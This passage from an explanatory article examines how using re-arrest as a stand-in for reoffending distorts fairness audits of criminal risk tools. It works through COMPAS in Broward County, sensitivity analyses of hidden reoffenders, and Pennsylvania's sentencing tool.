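# Re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and what it does to fairness audits of risk tools

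## What a re-arrest record captures and how fairness audits use it

A criminal risk tool is a scoring rule or statistical model that estimates a person's chance of a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. Judges and parole boards, especially in the United States, consult these tools when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. Two of the best known are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment, which scores nine facts about a defendant. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the typical tool as a classical statistical model with few inputs, such as age, pending charges and criminal history.

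A judge wants to know if a person will reoffend, which means committing a new crime after release, whether or not police arrest anyone for it. Nobody keeps a record of reoffending, but courts and police do record arrests, so developers train most tools on re-arrest, meaning a recorded new arrest within a set time after release.

Fairness audits compare a tool's performance across groups, usually Black and white defendants. They too check predictions against re-arrest, the available stand-in for reoffending. Such audits became more common after the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in 2016. Using re-arrest is a problem if the arrest probability, the chance that an offence leads to the offender's arrest, differs between groups. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, call this sampling bias because offences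 do not all have the same chance of entering the arrest data. For the model, it is label bias, a systematic error in the outcome used for training or auditing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses arrest data as one of its examples because policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods.

### From the offence to the arrest file

An offence appears as a re-arrest only if someone reports it or the police discover it, an officer records it as a crime, and the police identify a suspect and arrest them. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the offender's file looks the same as the file of someone who did not reoffend.

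The best American evidence on reporting comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks households about crimes they suffered, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police heard about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property ones. The figure was 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape or sexual assault. These estimates can change sharply from year to year (a year earlier they were 42% for robbery and 46% for rape or sexual assault), and those for 2024 rest on only half the usual sample, because the other half answered a new questionnaire. Some victims don't report because they fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble, while others doubt that the police would or could help, or think the matter private or trivial. Several of these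 reasons depend on who the offender is and how the victim regards the local police, so reporting can differ between groups before the police make any decision.

Drug possession, drug dealing and many traffic offences have no victim to report them. Police find these offences by stopping and searching people, so an offender's chance of being caught depends on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for such offences.

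Recording is the hardest step to see from outside. An officer who calms a fight on a doorstep and drives off may never record it. National figures exist for the later steps. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. "Cleared" covers arrests and "exceptional means", where the police know the offender but cannot make an arrest, for instance because the suspect has died.

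Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives a rough estimate of the share of crimes that pass both stages. Victims or others reported about 60% of violent crimes other than simple assault in 2024, and 47% of that is around 29%. The same calculation gives about 5% for property crime. The years and definitions don't match exactly, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The counts for 2025 show a similar pattern. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) estimates 2.16 million violent victimisations other than simple assault. The FBI estimates 1.12 million violent offences known to police in that year, and about 414,000 arrests for them. That is 52 police-recorded offences and 19 arrests for every 100 victimisations in the survey. Again, the categories overlap only partly. The survey excludes homicide and includes sexual assaults that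 fall outside the FBI's category of rape, and a single arrest can close several offences. The survey's estimates also depend on the questionnaire used. For 2024, the old one yields 6.7 million violent victimisations and the new one 8.2 million.

Arrest rates computed from police files alone will therefore be too high, because the denominator leaves out unreported crimes. Fogliato and colleagues treat their own rates as likely upper bounds for this reason. The national totals show that most offenses do not lead to an arrest, so arrest rates could differ widely between racial groups. But none of these totals is broken down by the offender's race, so we need other evidence to tell whether the rates do differ, and in which direction.

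### Repeat offending, mistaken arrests and prior records

So far we have considered offences one at a time, but a risk tool predicts whether a person will have any re-arrest during the follow-up period, and people who reoffend often do so more than once. If each offence has the same probability *p* of leading to arrest, independently of the others, the chance of at least one arrest after *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After five offences, that chance is 41% if *p* is 10% and 67% if *p* is 20%.

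A twofold difference per offence has shrunk to a 1.6-fold difference per person, while the gap in percentage points has grown from 10 to 26. After twenty offences the chances are 88% and 99%, and the gap has mostly closed. Very active offenders get caught sooner or later under either regime. This means that nobody can take an estimate of arrest probability per offence and plug it straight into an audit that counts persons; the auditor also needs to know how often people reoffend. (The independence assumption is generous, too. A first arrest may put someone in jail for the rest of the period, or make the person's face familiar to local officers.)

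Someone who reoffends but isn't re-arrested counts as a success in the data. Police also make the opposite error of arresting innocent people, since an arrest requires only probable cause, which is well short of proof. A group that police watch closely will have fewer reoffenders who avoid arrest and, plausibly, more innocent people with an arrest on file. Both raise its re-arrest rate relative to a group that police leave alone, so the two errors are unlikely to cancel out in a comparison between groups. Some researchers use new convictions instead of arrests. This excludes some mistaken arrests but misses more real offences, since prosecutors drop cases for lack of evidence or interest.

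Uneven policing distorts a risk tool's inputs as well as the outcome it predicts, because tools commonly use a person's criminal history. Suppose two people have each committed five offences, and the chance of arrest for each offence is 10% for one person and 20% for the other. On average, they will have 0.5 and 1 prior arrests. This twofold ratio stays the same however many offences they have committed, so arrest counts reflect the whole difference in policing, while a yes-or-no outcome reflects only part of it. A tool that adds points for each prior arrest will score the more heavily policed person higher for the same conduct. If policing stays the same, that person is also more likely to be re-arrested, so the higher score looks accurate when checked against re-arrest records. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) addresses this kind of loop, warning that algorithmic prediction can perpetuate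 or amplify inequality while looking objective.

### The audit measures in a worked example

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In each group, 400 people reoffend after release and 600 do not. A risk tool flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders and 180 of the 600 others as high risk in each group, so its error rates are the same for A and B.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome (here 40%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged (180 of 600, or 30%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag (120 of 400, also 30%). If both error rates are equal across groups, the tool satisfies a standard called equalized odds.

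Predictive parity, which can be checked from the same table, requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group. In the example, 280 of 460 do, or 60.9%. Calibration across groups extends the requirement to every score. With only two scores, that adds the unflagged people, of whom 120 in 540 reoffend, or 22%, in both A and B. The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Counting ties as half, the tool in the example gets 0.70, which is realistic, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with values between 0.64 and 0.73.

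Now suppose the police re-arrest 75% of the reoffenders in A and 50% of those in B, regardless of their scores, and nobody else. An auditor who has only the arrest records will get the figures in the two right-hand columns, even though neither the tool nor anyone's conduct has changed.

| Measure | By reoffence, A and B | By re-arrest, A | By re-arrest, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
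| False positive rate | 30% (180 of 600) | 35.7% (250 of 700) | 40% (320 of 800) |
| False negative rate | 30% (120 of 400) | 30% (90 of 300) | 30% (60 of 200) |
| Flagged people with the outcome | 60.9% (280 of 460) | 45.7% (210 of 460) | 30.4% (140 of 460) |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Share flagged | 46% | 46% | 46% |

Reoffenders who avoid arrest account for the whole change. In A, 70 flagged reoffenders avoid arrest, so the auditor counts them as false positives along with the 180 flagged people who did not reoffend, for a total of 250. In B, 140 avoid arrest, and the total is 320. The tool now looks harsh on B by two measures, since it seems to flag more of the people there who don't reoffend and its flags seem to be correct less often. An auditor who accepted these results might raise the cut-off for B. The tool, which had performed equally well in both groups, would then miss more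 reoffenders in B than in A.

When base rates differ between groups, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. In the example, the true base rates are equal and the tool satisfies both. But the re-arrest base rates are 30% and 20%, so an auditor using re-arrest data would face this trade-off solely because of policing.

The false negative rate is unaffected only under the strong assumption that arrest does not depend on the score. People with high scores tend to have long records, and the police may already know them. If B still has 200 re-arrests, but 170 fall on flagged reoffenders and 30 on unflagged ones, the measured false negative rate drops to 15%, half its true value. Mistaken arrests raise the rate instead. If the police make the original 200 re-arrests and also arrest 30 of the 600 people in B who did nothing, at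 the same rate whether or not they were flagged, the measured rate rises from 30% to 35%.

The reverse case is probably more worrying. Suppose a tool trained on re-arrest gives a score of 30% to everyone in both groups whose chance of re-arrest is 30%. The tool will pass an audit for calibration on re-arrest. But a 30% chance of re-arrest means a 40% chance of reoffence in A (0.30 divided by 0.75) and a 60% chance in B (0.30 divided by 0.50). A judge who detains everyone at or above that score will therefore detain some people from A while releasing people from B who are just as likely to reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues make the general point that a tool can look fair as a predictor of re-arrest but be unfair, by the same measures, as a predictor of reoffence. Which real group corresponds to A has to be settled with data, and the answer may differ between drug offences and assaults.

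In the table, the share flagged is 46% in both groups under either outcome, because calculating it doesn't require outcome data. Label bias can affect this number only through the tool's training data and inputs such as prior arrests. That makes the measure robust but rather uninformative, since a difference between groups could come from conduct, policing or the tool.

Researchers use the share flagged, or the error rates, to measure disparate impact, meaning that a tool burdens one group more heavily. In law, disparate impact is a ground of liability. An institution can be liable for a policy's disproportionate effect on a group even without evidence of intent (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2025). The Department of Justice (2025) removed that liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes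 that receive federal money. Other departments followed in 2026, including the Department of Transportation (2026) and, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), Health and Human Services.

### What researchers have measured, and what auditors assume

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that little research had tried to measure how much bias the problem in the example causes in real tools. They did find extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime, and several ways these differences could bias a tool. They write that most tests for algorithmic bias effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending.

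The missing step is hard because, as the arithmetic above suggests, a researcher would need each group's probability of arrest for the offences that released people commit, along with some idea of how often they commit them and whether the police catch high scorers more readily than low scorers. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) made one of the few attempts, by estimating the offences that don't appear in arrest records.

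Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) surveyed 56 US studies and report that 79% conclude that AI can or does add bias to risk assessment. Historical court records are one of the two sources of bias that the studies name most often. The percentage does not show how large the bias is or whom it hurts.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that error rates are a poor measure of the cost of fairness when the outcome used to calculate them is biased. In the COMPAS data, they estimate a racial gap of 12 to 19 percentage points between otherwise similar people. The argument about error rates seems right, and it is the same one made in the worked example. The estimate is harder to interpret, because reading the gap as bias in arrests requires assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics offend at the same rate, and Cofone and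 Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist.

Ordinary fairness audits use re-arrest as if it were a sound measure of reoffending. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) is a good example because it is thorough in other respects. Joshi trained four models, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, on a public file from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The paper reports 250,000 observations, though its tables add up to 25,750. Joshi split the data into 250 parts, tested each model on each part after training it on the others, and used the spread of the 250 results to judge whether a difference between Black and white people could be due to chance.

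Whether a model counts as fair depends on the definition of fairness. In all four models, the false positive rate was higher for Black people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. (A "positive" here is a prediction of recidivism, whereas Joshi uses the term for a prediction of no recidivism.) Three of the four models failed the test of calibration across groups. But among people predicted not to recidivate, a larger share of white people than Black people did not, which Joshi counts as unfair to white people. Two of the models also gave white people a better prediction when Joshi changed only their recorded race. Joshi concludes that the field needs stricter definitions of fairness.

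The paper does not discuss arrest as a stand-in for offending. It refers to people who "truly will not return to prison", but the outcome in the Institute's file is a new arrest within three years of the start of parole supervision, which is neither a return to prison nor a reoffence. Significance tests don't help with this, because they guard against the effects of chance, which shrink as the sample grows, while a difference in arrest probability stays the same size. With enough data, the false gap between A and B in the worked example would pass any significance test.

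Joshi's paper is one example of a widespread habit. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) objected that computer scientists were using risk-tool datasets, especially ProPublica's, to benchmark new algorithms without accounting for how criminal justice works, although such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors. Five years later, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found that field studies of risk tools rarely discuss distortions such as sampling bias. These studies usually take re-arrest or a new conviction as the outcome, but many crimes go unreported, so researchers miss them even with full access to police and court files. The studies also have no outcome data for people whom a judge never releases.

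The choice of fairness measure adds to the difficulty. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies reported worse prediction for defendants of colour. That finding is based on predictive parity, and they point out that equalized odds might have led to a different one. In the worked example, a difference in arrest probability distorts predictive parity the most, producing a gap of 15 percentage points where the true gap is zero.

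They advise putting more trust in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court or failure to comply with parole conditions. This is sensible for court appearances, since the court knows who was absent, though missing a hearing differs from committing a new crime. Parole compliance is a weaker candidate because an officer who visits more often and orders more drug tests will find more violations, which gives the record much the same flaw as an arrest file.

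## COMPAS in Broward County, Florida

COMPAS turned the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds into a public controversy. In 2016 ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with records of new arrests and concluded from its error rates that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS (now called Equivant), used the same records to argue that its predictions were about equally reliable for Black and white people.

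### ProPublica's audit and Northpointe's reply

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 with a pretrial score, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted people with medium or high scores as flagged, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

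The reporters then searched court records up to April 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. They counted someone as a recidivist if a new offence within two years led to a jail booking. They excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. The main comparison covers 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

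| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Re-arrest rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it gave a low score to almost half of the white defendants but just over a quarter of the Black ones. Even when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as a flag, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. In a regression that adjusted for prior offences, age, sex and later re-arrest, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium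 or high score.

Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, answered that a tool is fair if its flags are right equally often for Black and white defendants, and the last row of the table shows that COMPAS came close. They also pointed out that the AUC was about the same for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, writing independently, also tested calibration, and COMPAS passed. This standard makes sense for a judge, who sees a score and needs to know how much risk goes with it, whatever the defendant's race. The groups differed more at low scores, where 35% of unflagged Black defendants and 29% of unflagged white defendants had a new arrest.

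### Why both sets of figures could be right

The two sides were measuring different things, and simple algebra connects them. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In a group of *N* people, the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people with the outcome and *N*(1 − *p*)FPR people without it. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

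FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

A group's false positive rate equals its odds of re-arrest, times its ratio of false to true positives, times its true positive rate. In Broward County, this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If two groups have different re-arrest rates but the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova (2017) was one of several researchers who proved this, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

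The identity also shows how much of the gap the base rates explain. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would be 27.5%, still 17 points below the Black rate. The actual gap is 21 points, so base rates account for most of it, but COMPAS also flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who were later arrested again.

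In all of this, *p* is the rate of re-arrest. ProPublica described white defendants with a new arrest as having "re-offended", and Northpointe's 2009 validation study had defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest with a charge and a filing. The reporters knew of the problem, since they cited a study of another tool whose Canadian authors suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of true recidivism. But neither side adjusted for it. If part of the 12-point difference in re-arrest rates comes from policing, then the impossibility result justifies less of the gap in error rates than Northpointe's defenders supposed.

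A simpler error also inflated the base rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to only some defendants. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped later defendants who had no new arrest but kept those who did. This left 998 extra people in the file, all with a new arrest, and raised the number of two-year recidivists by 44%.

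Without the recidivists added by mistake, the re-arrest rates fall from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white ones. The false positive rates stay the same, because the mistake added nobody to the group without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, since COMPAS had flagged the extra people about as often as the other recidivists. But predictive value drops to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white ones. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly weakens Northpointe's. Barenstein notes that Northpointe's reply relied on the same faulty file.

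### Adding the people whom police did not catch

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examine how the audit's results would change if some white reoffenders had escaped arrest. They treat the number who escaped as unknown and work out how the fairness measures change with it, a method called sensitivity analysis.

Hidden reoffenders are people who committed a new offence but have no new arrest. Their share of everyone in the group, α, is unknown. It is the sum of α₁, for the hidden reoffenders whom the tool flagged, and α₀, for those it did not.

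Fogliato and colleagues then make two assumptions, which they call implausible but convenient. They assume that police never arrest an innocent person, so every recorded re-arrest is a real reoffence. They also assume that the records capture every Black reoffender. Under these assumptions, α stands for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with Black ones.

Under these assumptions, correcting the table for white defendants requires only moving people from the "no new arrest" rows to the "new arrest" rows. Let TP and FP be the shares of the group who were flagged with and without a new arrest, and FN and TN the shares who were unflagged with and without one. An asterisk marks a measure calculated on reoffending.

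- FPR* = (FP − α₁) / (FP + TN − α)
- FNR* = (FN + α₀) / (FN + TP + α)
- PPV* = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP)

For a given α, each measure reaches its limits when the tool has flagged either all of the hidden reoffenders or none of them. This gives the bounds:

- (FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)
- FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)
- PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FP)

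Setting α to 0.12 would raise the white rate of reoffending from 39% to 51%, equal to the Black rate. In ProPublica's table, that means 294 of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended without being re-arrested, so police would have missed 23% of the white people who reoffended. The 1,194 white defendants who did not reoffend would include only 55 false positives if COMPAS had flagged all 294, and the full 349 counted in the table if it had flagged none of them.

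For the middle case in the table below, we assume that COMPAS flagged 52% of the hidden reoffenders (154 of 294), the same rate as for white people with a new arrest.

| Measure | White, as recorded | White, all 294 flagged | White, 154 flagged | White, none flagged | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 4.6% | 16.3% | 29.2% | 44.9% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 36.6% | 47.7% | 59.9% | 28.0% |
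| Predictive value | 59.1% | 93.6% | 77.2% | 59.1% | 63.0% |

In the middle case, equal rates of reoffending would not remove the racial gaps, even though the gaps follow from unequal base rates in the impossibility result. The gap in false positive rates grows from 21 points to 29, and the gap in false negative rates stays at 20. Predictive parity, Northpointe's main defence, also fails, because a flagged white defendant would be 14 points more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. Even in the extreme cases, white defendants have a much lower false positive rate and a much higher false negative rate than Black defendants.

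The ProPublica error makes little difference here. With Barenstein's corrected counts, equalising the two groups requires an α of about 0.126. The white false positive rate then lies between 7% and 29%, and is 17% in the middle case.

### How much the answer depends on who is hidden

The bounds are wide because they allow for any pattern in who gets caught. At one extreme, every white reoffender who escaped arrest had a medium or high score, and at the other, every one had a low score. Arrest records cannot rule out either extreme, but neither is likely. Fogliato and colleagues ran simulations in which the chance of being caught rose or fell smoothly with a person's risk, and found that the reoffenders who escaped arrest were spread across the range of scores. They call their own bounds overly conservative.

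Under their formulas, the racial gap in false positive rates shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, because only then does the true white rate exceed the recorded one. The gap in false negative rates shrinks only if COMPAS flagged more than 52% of them, because only then is the true white rate below the recorded one. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap must be at least as large as ProPublica reported, whatever the value of α. If COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders, both gaps are larger.

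That middle range seems the most plausible. COMPAS flagged 23% of white defendants with no new arrest and 52% of those with one, and it would probably have flagged people who reoffended without being caught at a rate between the two. At α = 0.12, this assumption narrows the white false positive rate to 16–23%, the false negative rate to 48–54%, and predictive value to 67–77%. The assumption could fail if, for example, police were much better at catching low scorers, because the hidden reoffenders would then have higher scores than the people with a new arrest.

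A stronger assumption, that all reoffenders within a racial group have the same chance of arrest regardless of age, record or score, gives a single answer instead of a range. As in the earlier worked example, the false negative rate then stays the same, and the true predictive value is the recorded one divided by the share of reoffenders whom police catch. The middle column of the table uses this assumption. Fogliato and colleagues consider it unrealistic because police attention varies so much by type of offence.

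Fogliato and colleagues also tried to estimate the hidden share from the arrest data alone. If some kinds of people are certain to reoffend, their re-arrest rate must equal the share of reoffenders whom police catch, so the highest predicted risk of re-arrest in a group gives that share. With four types of model, this method put the hidden share at 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders. Another estimator, which assumes that each person is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, gave about 55% and 43%. They attribute the higher figures for white reoffenders to failed assumptions and weak models. Estimates this far apart are not much use, so finding α requires evidence from outside the arrest data.

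The assumption about Black defendants is convenient, but the direction of the result depends on it. Without it, the same bounds apply to each group separately, but with four unknown quantities the formulas no longer determine whether the racial gap widens or narrows. Suppose instead that all white outcomes are known, that 10% of the Black defendants are hidden reoffenders, and that COMPAS flagged them as often as it flagged Black defendants with a new arrest. The Black false positive rate then falls from 45% to 38%, and the racial gap narrows to 14 points.

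So the finding that the true gap is wider depends on police missing more white reoffenders than Black ones. Fogliato and colleagues think this is likely for drug crimes and other minor offences. But they cite limited evidence that unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests for violent crime, and police records of assault and robbery suggest that police miss more Black offenders than white ones. COMPAS's general score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so the right α for Broward County depends on the mix of offences there.

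### Ranking and calibration

Northpointe's other defences are also sensitive to hidden reoffenders. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both groups. If 5% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, or from almost random to very good. The AUC reaches the low end only if the hidden reoffenders had the lowest scores among white defendants with no new arrest, and the high end only if they had the highest.

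Assuming a constant chance of arrest, the AUC for white defendants at α = 0.12 is about 0.74. The recorded AUC is lower because roughly one in five white people with no new arrest is then a hidden reoffender. When such a person is compared with someone who has a new arrest, either is equally likely to have the higher score, since both reoffended, and these comparisons pull the recorded AUC towards 0.5. Northpointe reported equal accuracy for Black and white defendants, but on these figures COMPAS would rank white defendants modestly better.

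The usual test of calibration is a regression that predicts re-arrest from the score. COMPAS passes if adding race does not significantly improve the prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found that it might fail at an α of 0.04, or roughly 100 white defendants, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores. At 0.07, or roughly 170, it might fail whatever their scores. Both values are well below the 0.12 that equalises the two groups.

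A second test compares Black and white re-arrest rates at each of the ten scores. COMPAS passes comfortably on the recorded data (*p* = 0.49), but would fail with 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded rates already differ most. If no more than about a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score can be hidden, 30 are needed, with scores of 6, 7 and 8. It takes fewer hidden reoffenders to fail this test than the regression because this test can detect a discrepancy at a single score, while the regression tests for a shift between the groups across the whole scale.

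These numbers come from an adversarial exercise in which the researchers placed the hidden reoffenders where they would do the most to make COMPAS fail the test. Failing means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be too small to matter to a judge. And when Fogliato and colleagues corrected the data with one set of their estimated hidden shares, about 13% of white and 7% of Black reoffenders, COMPAS still passed the regression test. Passing on re-arrest therefore tells us little about calibration on reoffence, but these results don't show that COMPAS is badly calibrated. The same method can also work in a tool's favour, as it does for a model that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data.

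### Whether a fairness constraint can correct the bias

If re-arrest is a biased outcome, a developer might try to compensate by forcing a model to treat the groups more equally. Fogliato and colleagues tested two methods that train or adjust a model to even out its error rates, and compared them with an ordinary regression and COMPAS, setting the cut-offs so that each flagged about 30% of defendants. No pattern of hidden reoffenders up to α = 0.2 could make the true error rates equal for COMPAS or the ordinary regression, but equality became possible for the two constrained models once α passed 0.08. A constraint imposed on re-arrest data can thus bring a model closer to fairness on reoffence, though this experiment did not measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

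Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint may not make society less safe, even though it makes a model worse at predicting re-arrest. If the constraint moves predictions toward actual offending, the lost accuracy had no value. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, but hold that it does not reduce safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests.

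This reasoning is sound, but it needs an estimate of that bias, which their data cannot supply. Their main file contains 60,789 COMPAS scores and no re-arrest outcome, so the gap of 12 to 19 points they report between otherwise similar people is a gap in scores. A third of these scores are for the risk of missing court. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of prior arrests or convictions. They also conclude that AI amplifies bias, because Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score and 2.66 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction from a regression trained on the file. But that regression predicts COMPAS scores, so the comparison cannot show what happens to bias in arrests either.

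Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used a follow-up file of 6,216 people to identify who reoffended. They cite ProPublica and Barenstein for the file, and Barenstein's corrected dataset contains exactly 6,216 people. Their measure of reoffending therefore appears to be ProPublica's record of new arrests. A test against that record can show how much accuracy a constrained model loses in predicting re-arrest, but not whether the model is better at predicting reoffending, which is the claim at issue.

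Their results are also easy to misread, because the article defines a "positive" as a high-risk prediction in one place and as a low-risk prediction in its conclusion. Only the second definition fits their counts. It implies re-arrest rates of 42% for Black people and 29% for everyone else, close to Barenstein's corrected figures. The first would give 58% and 71%, which contradicts the source data by making Black people less likely to be re-arrested than others.

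The study tested two constraints: demographic parity, which requires the model to flag an equal share of each group, and equalized odds. It compared each constrained model with its own unconstrained model. The results below come from the study's counts for 1,244 people, 441 of whom had a new arrest, with "positive" taken to mean low risk.

| Model | Black people flagged (of 621) | Others flagged (of 623) | People with a new arrest flagged (of 441) | Predictions that match the re-arrest record |
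|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 218 | 82 | 210 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 9 | 20 | 66% |
| Unconstrained | 296 | 135 | 290 | 77% |
| Equalized odds | 156 | 63 | 180 | 76% |

The model with demographic parity achieved it by flagging almost nobody. It labeled 607 of the 621 Black people low risk, including 250 of the 262 who had a new arrest. Labeling everyone low risk would have matched the arrest record 65% of the time, so this model was barely better than having no tool. Bias in arrests could justify its predictions only if nearly all of those 250 arrests were mistaken or irrelevant.

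The equalized-odds result supports their argument much better. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even when measured against the supposedly biased record. The model flagged 110 fewer people with a new arrest and 102 fewer people without one, changes that nearly cancel out if both kinds of error count equally. But it flagged only about half as many people as the unconstrained model, and raising that model's cut-off might have had a similar effect. Comparing models that flag the same share of people, as Fogliato and colleagues did, would have separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of flagging fewer people. The constraint also did not equalise errors on the follow-up record, where the model still missed 51% of Black people and 72% of other people with a new arrest.

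If the problem with arrest data is that police miss more white reoffenders, white defendants are riskier than their records suggest, and a corrected model should flag more of them, but both constrained models flagged fewer. Lower predictions for Black defendants would be right only if many of their arrests were mistaken, or were for conduct that should not count against them.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's best argument is probably that judges mainly worry about violence, while the outcome behind COMPAS includes any misdemeanour, so releasing someone with a high risk of re-arrest may do little harm. The direct remedy is to predict violent crime instead, but in Broward County that did not remove the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants. When ProPublica checked COMPAS's separate violence score against new arrests for violent crimes, the false positive rates were 38% for Black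 defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38% and 63%.

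## Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool

Unlike COMPAS, Pennsylvania's tool seemed to err in favour of Black people. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes guidelines for judges, built the tool and reported that it appeared to overstate the risk of white offenders.

### Five drafts and a change of outcome

A 2010 state law required the Commission to adopt a risk tool for sentencing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* (2019) traces the law to a prison population that had quadrupled and had stark racial disparities. Lawmakers wanted the tool to help judges identify low-risk people and send them to alternative programmes instead of prison. The Commission published its first proposal in 2015 and its fifth in 2019.

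To build the tool, the Commission followed 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 for three years, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.2*. It used logistic regression to choose seven factors: age, sex, the number of prior convictions, the types of offence in those convictions, the type of the current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. Points for these factors add up to a score of at most 18. In the adopted version, people with fewer than 5 points are low risk (about 18% of offenders), those with 12 or more are high risk (4%), and everyone else is "typical". The Commission left out race, and also county, which many commentators saw as a proxy for race.

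The outcome changed along the way. In the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), published that April, recidivism meant a re-arrest in Pennsylvania for any felony or misdemeanour within three years, or a return to state prison for a technical violation, such as breaking a parole condition. The adopted definition, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1*, excludes technical violations and counts a re-arrest only if it results in a conviction. (Acceptance into certain diversion programmes counts as a conviction.)

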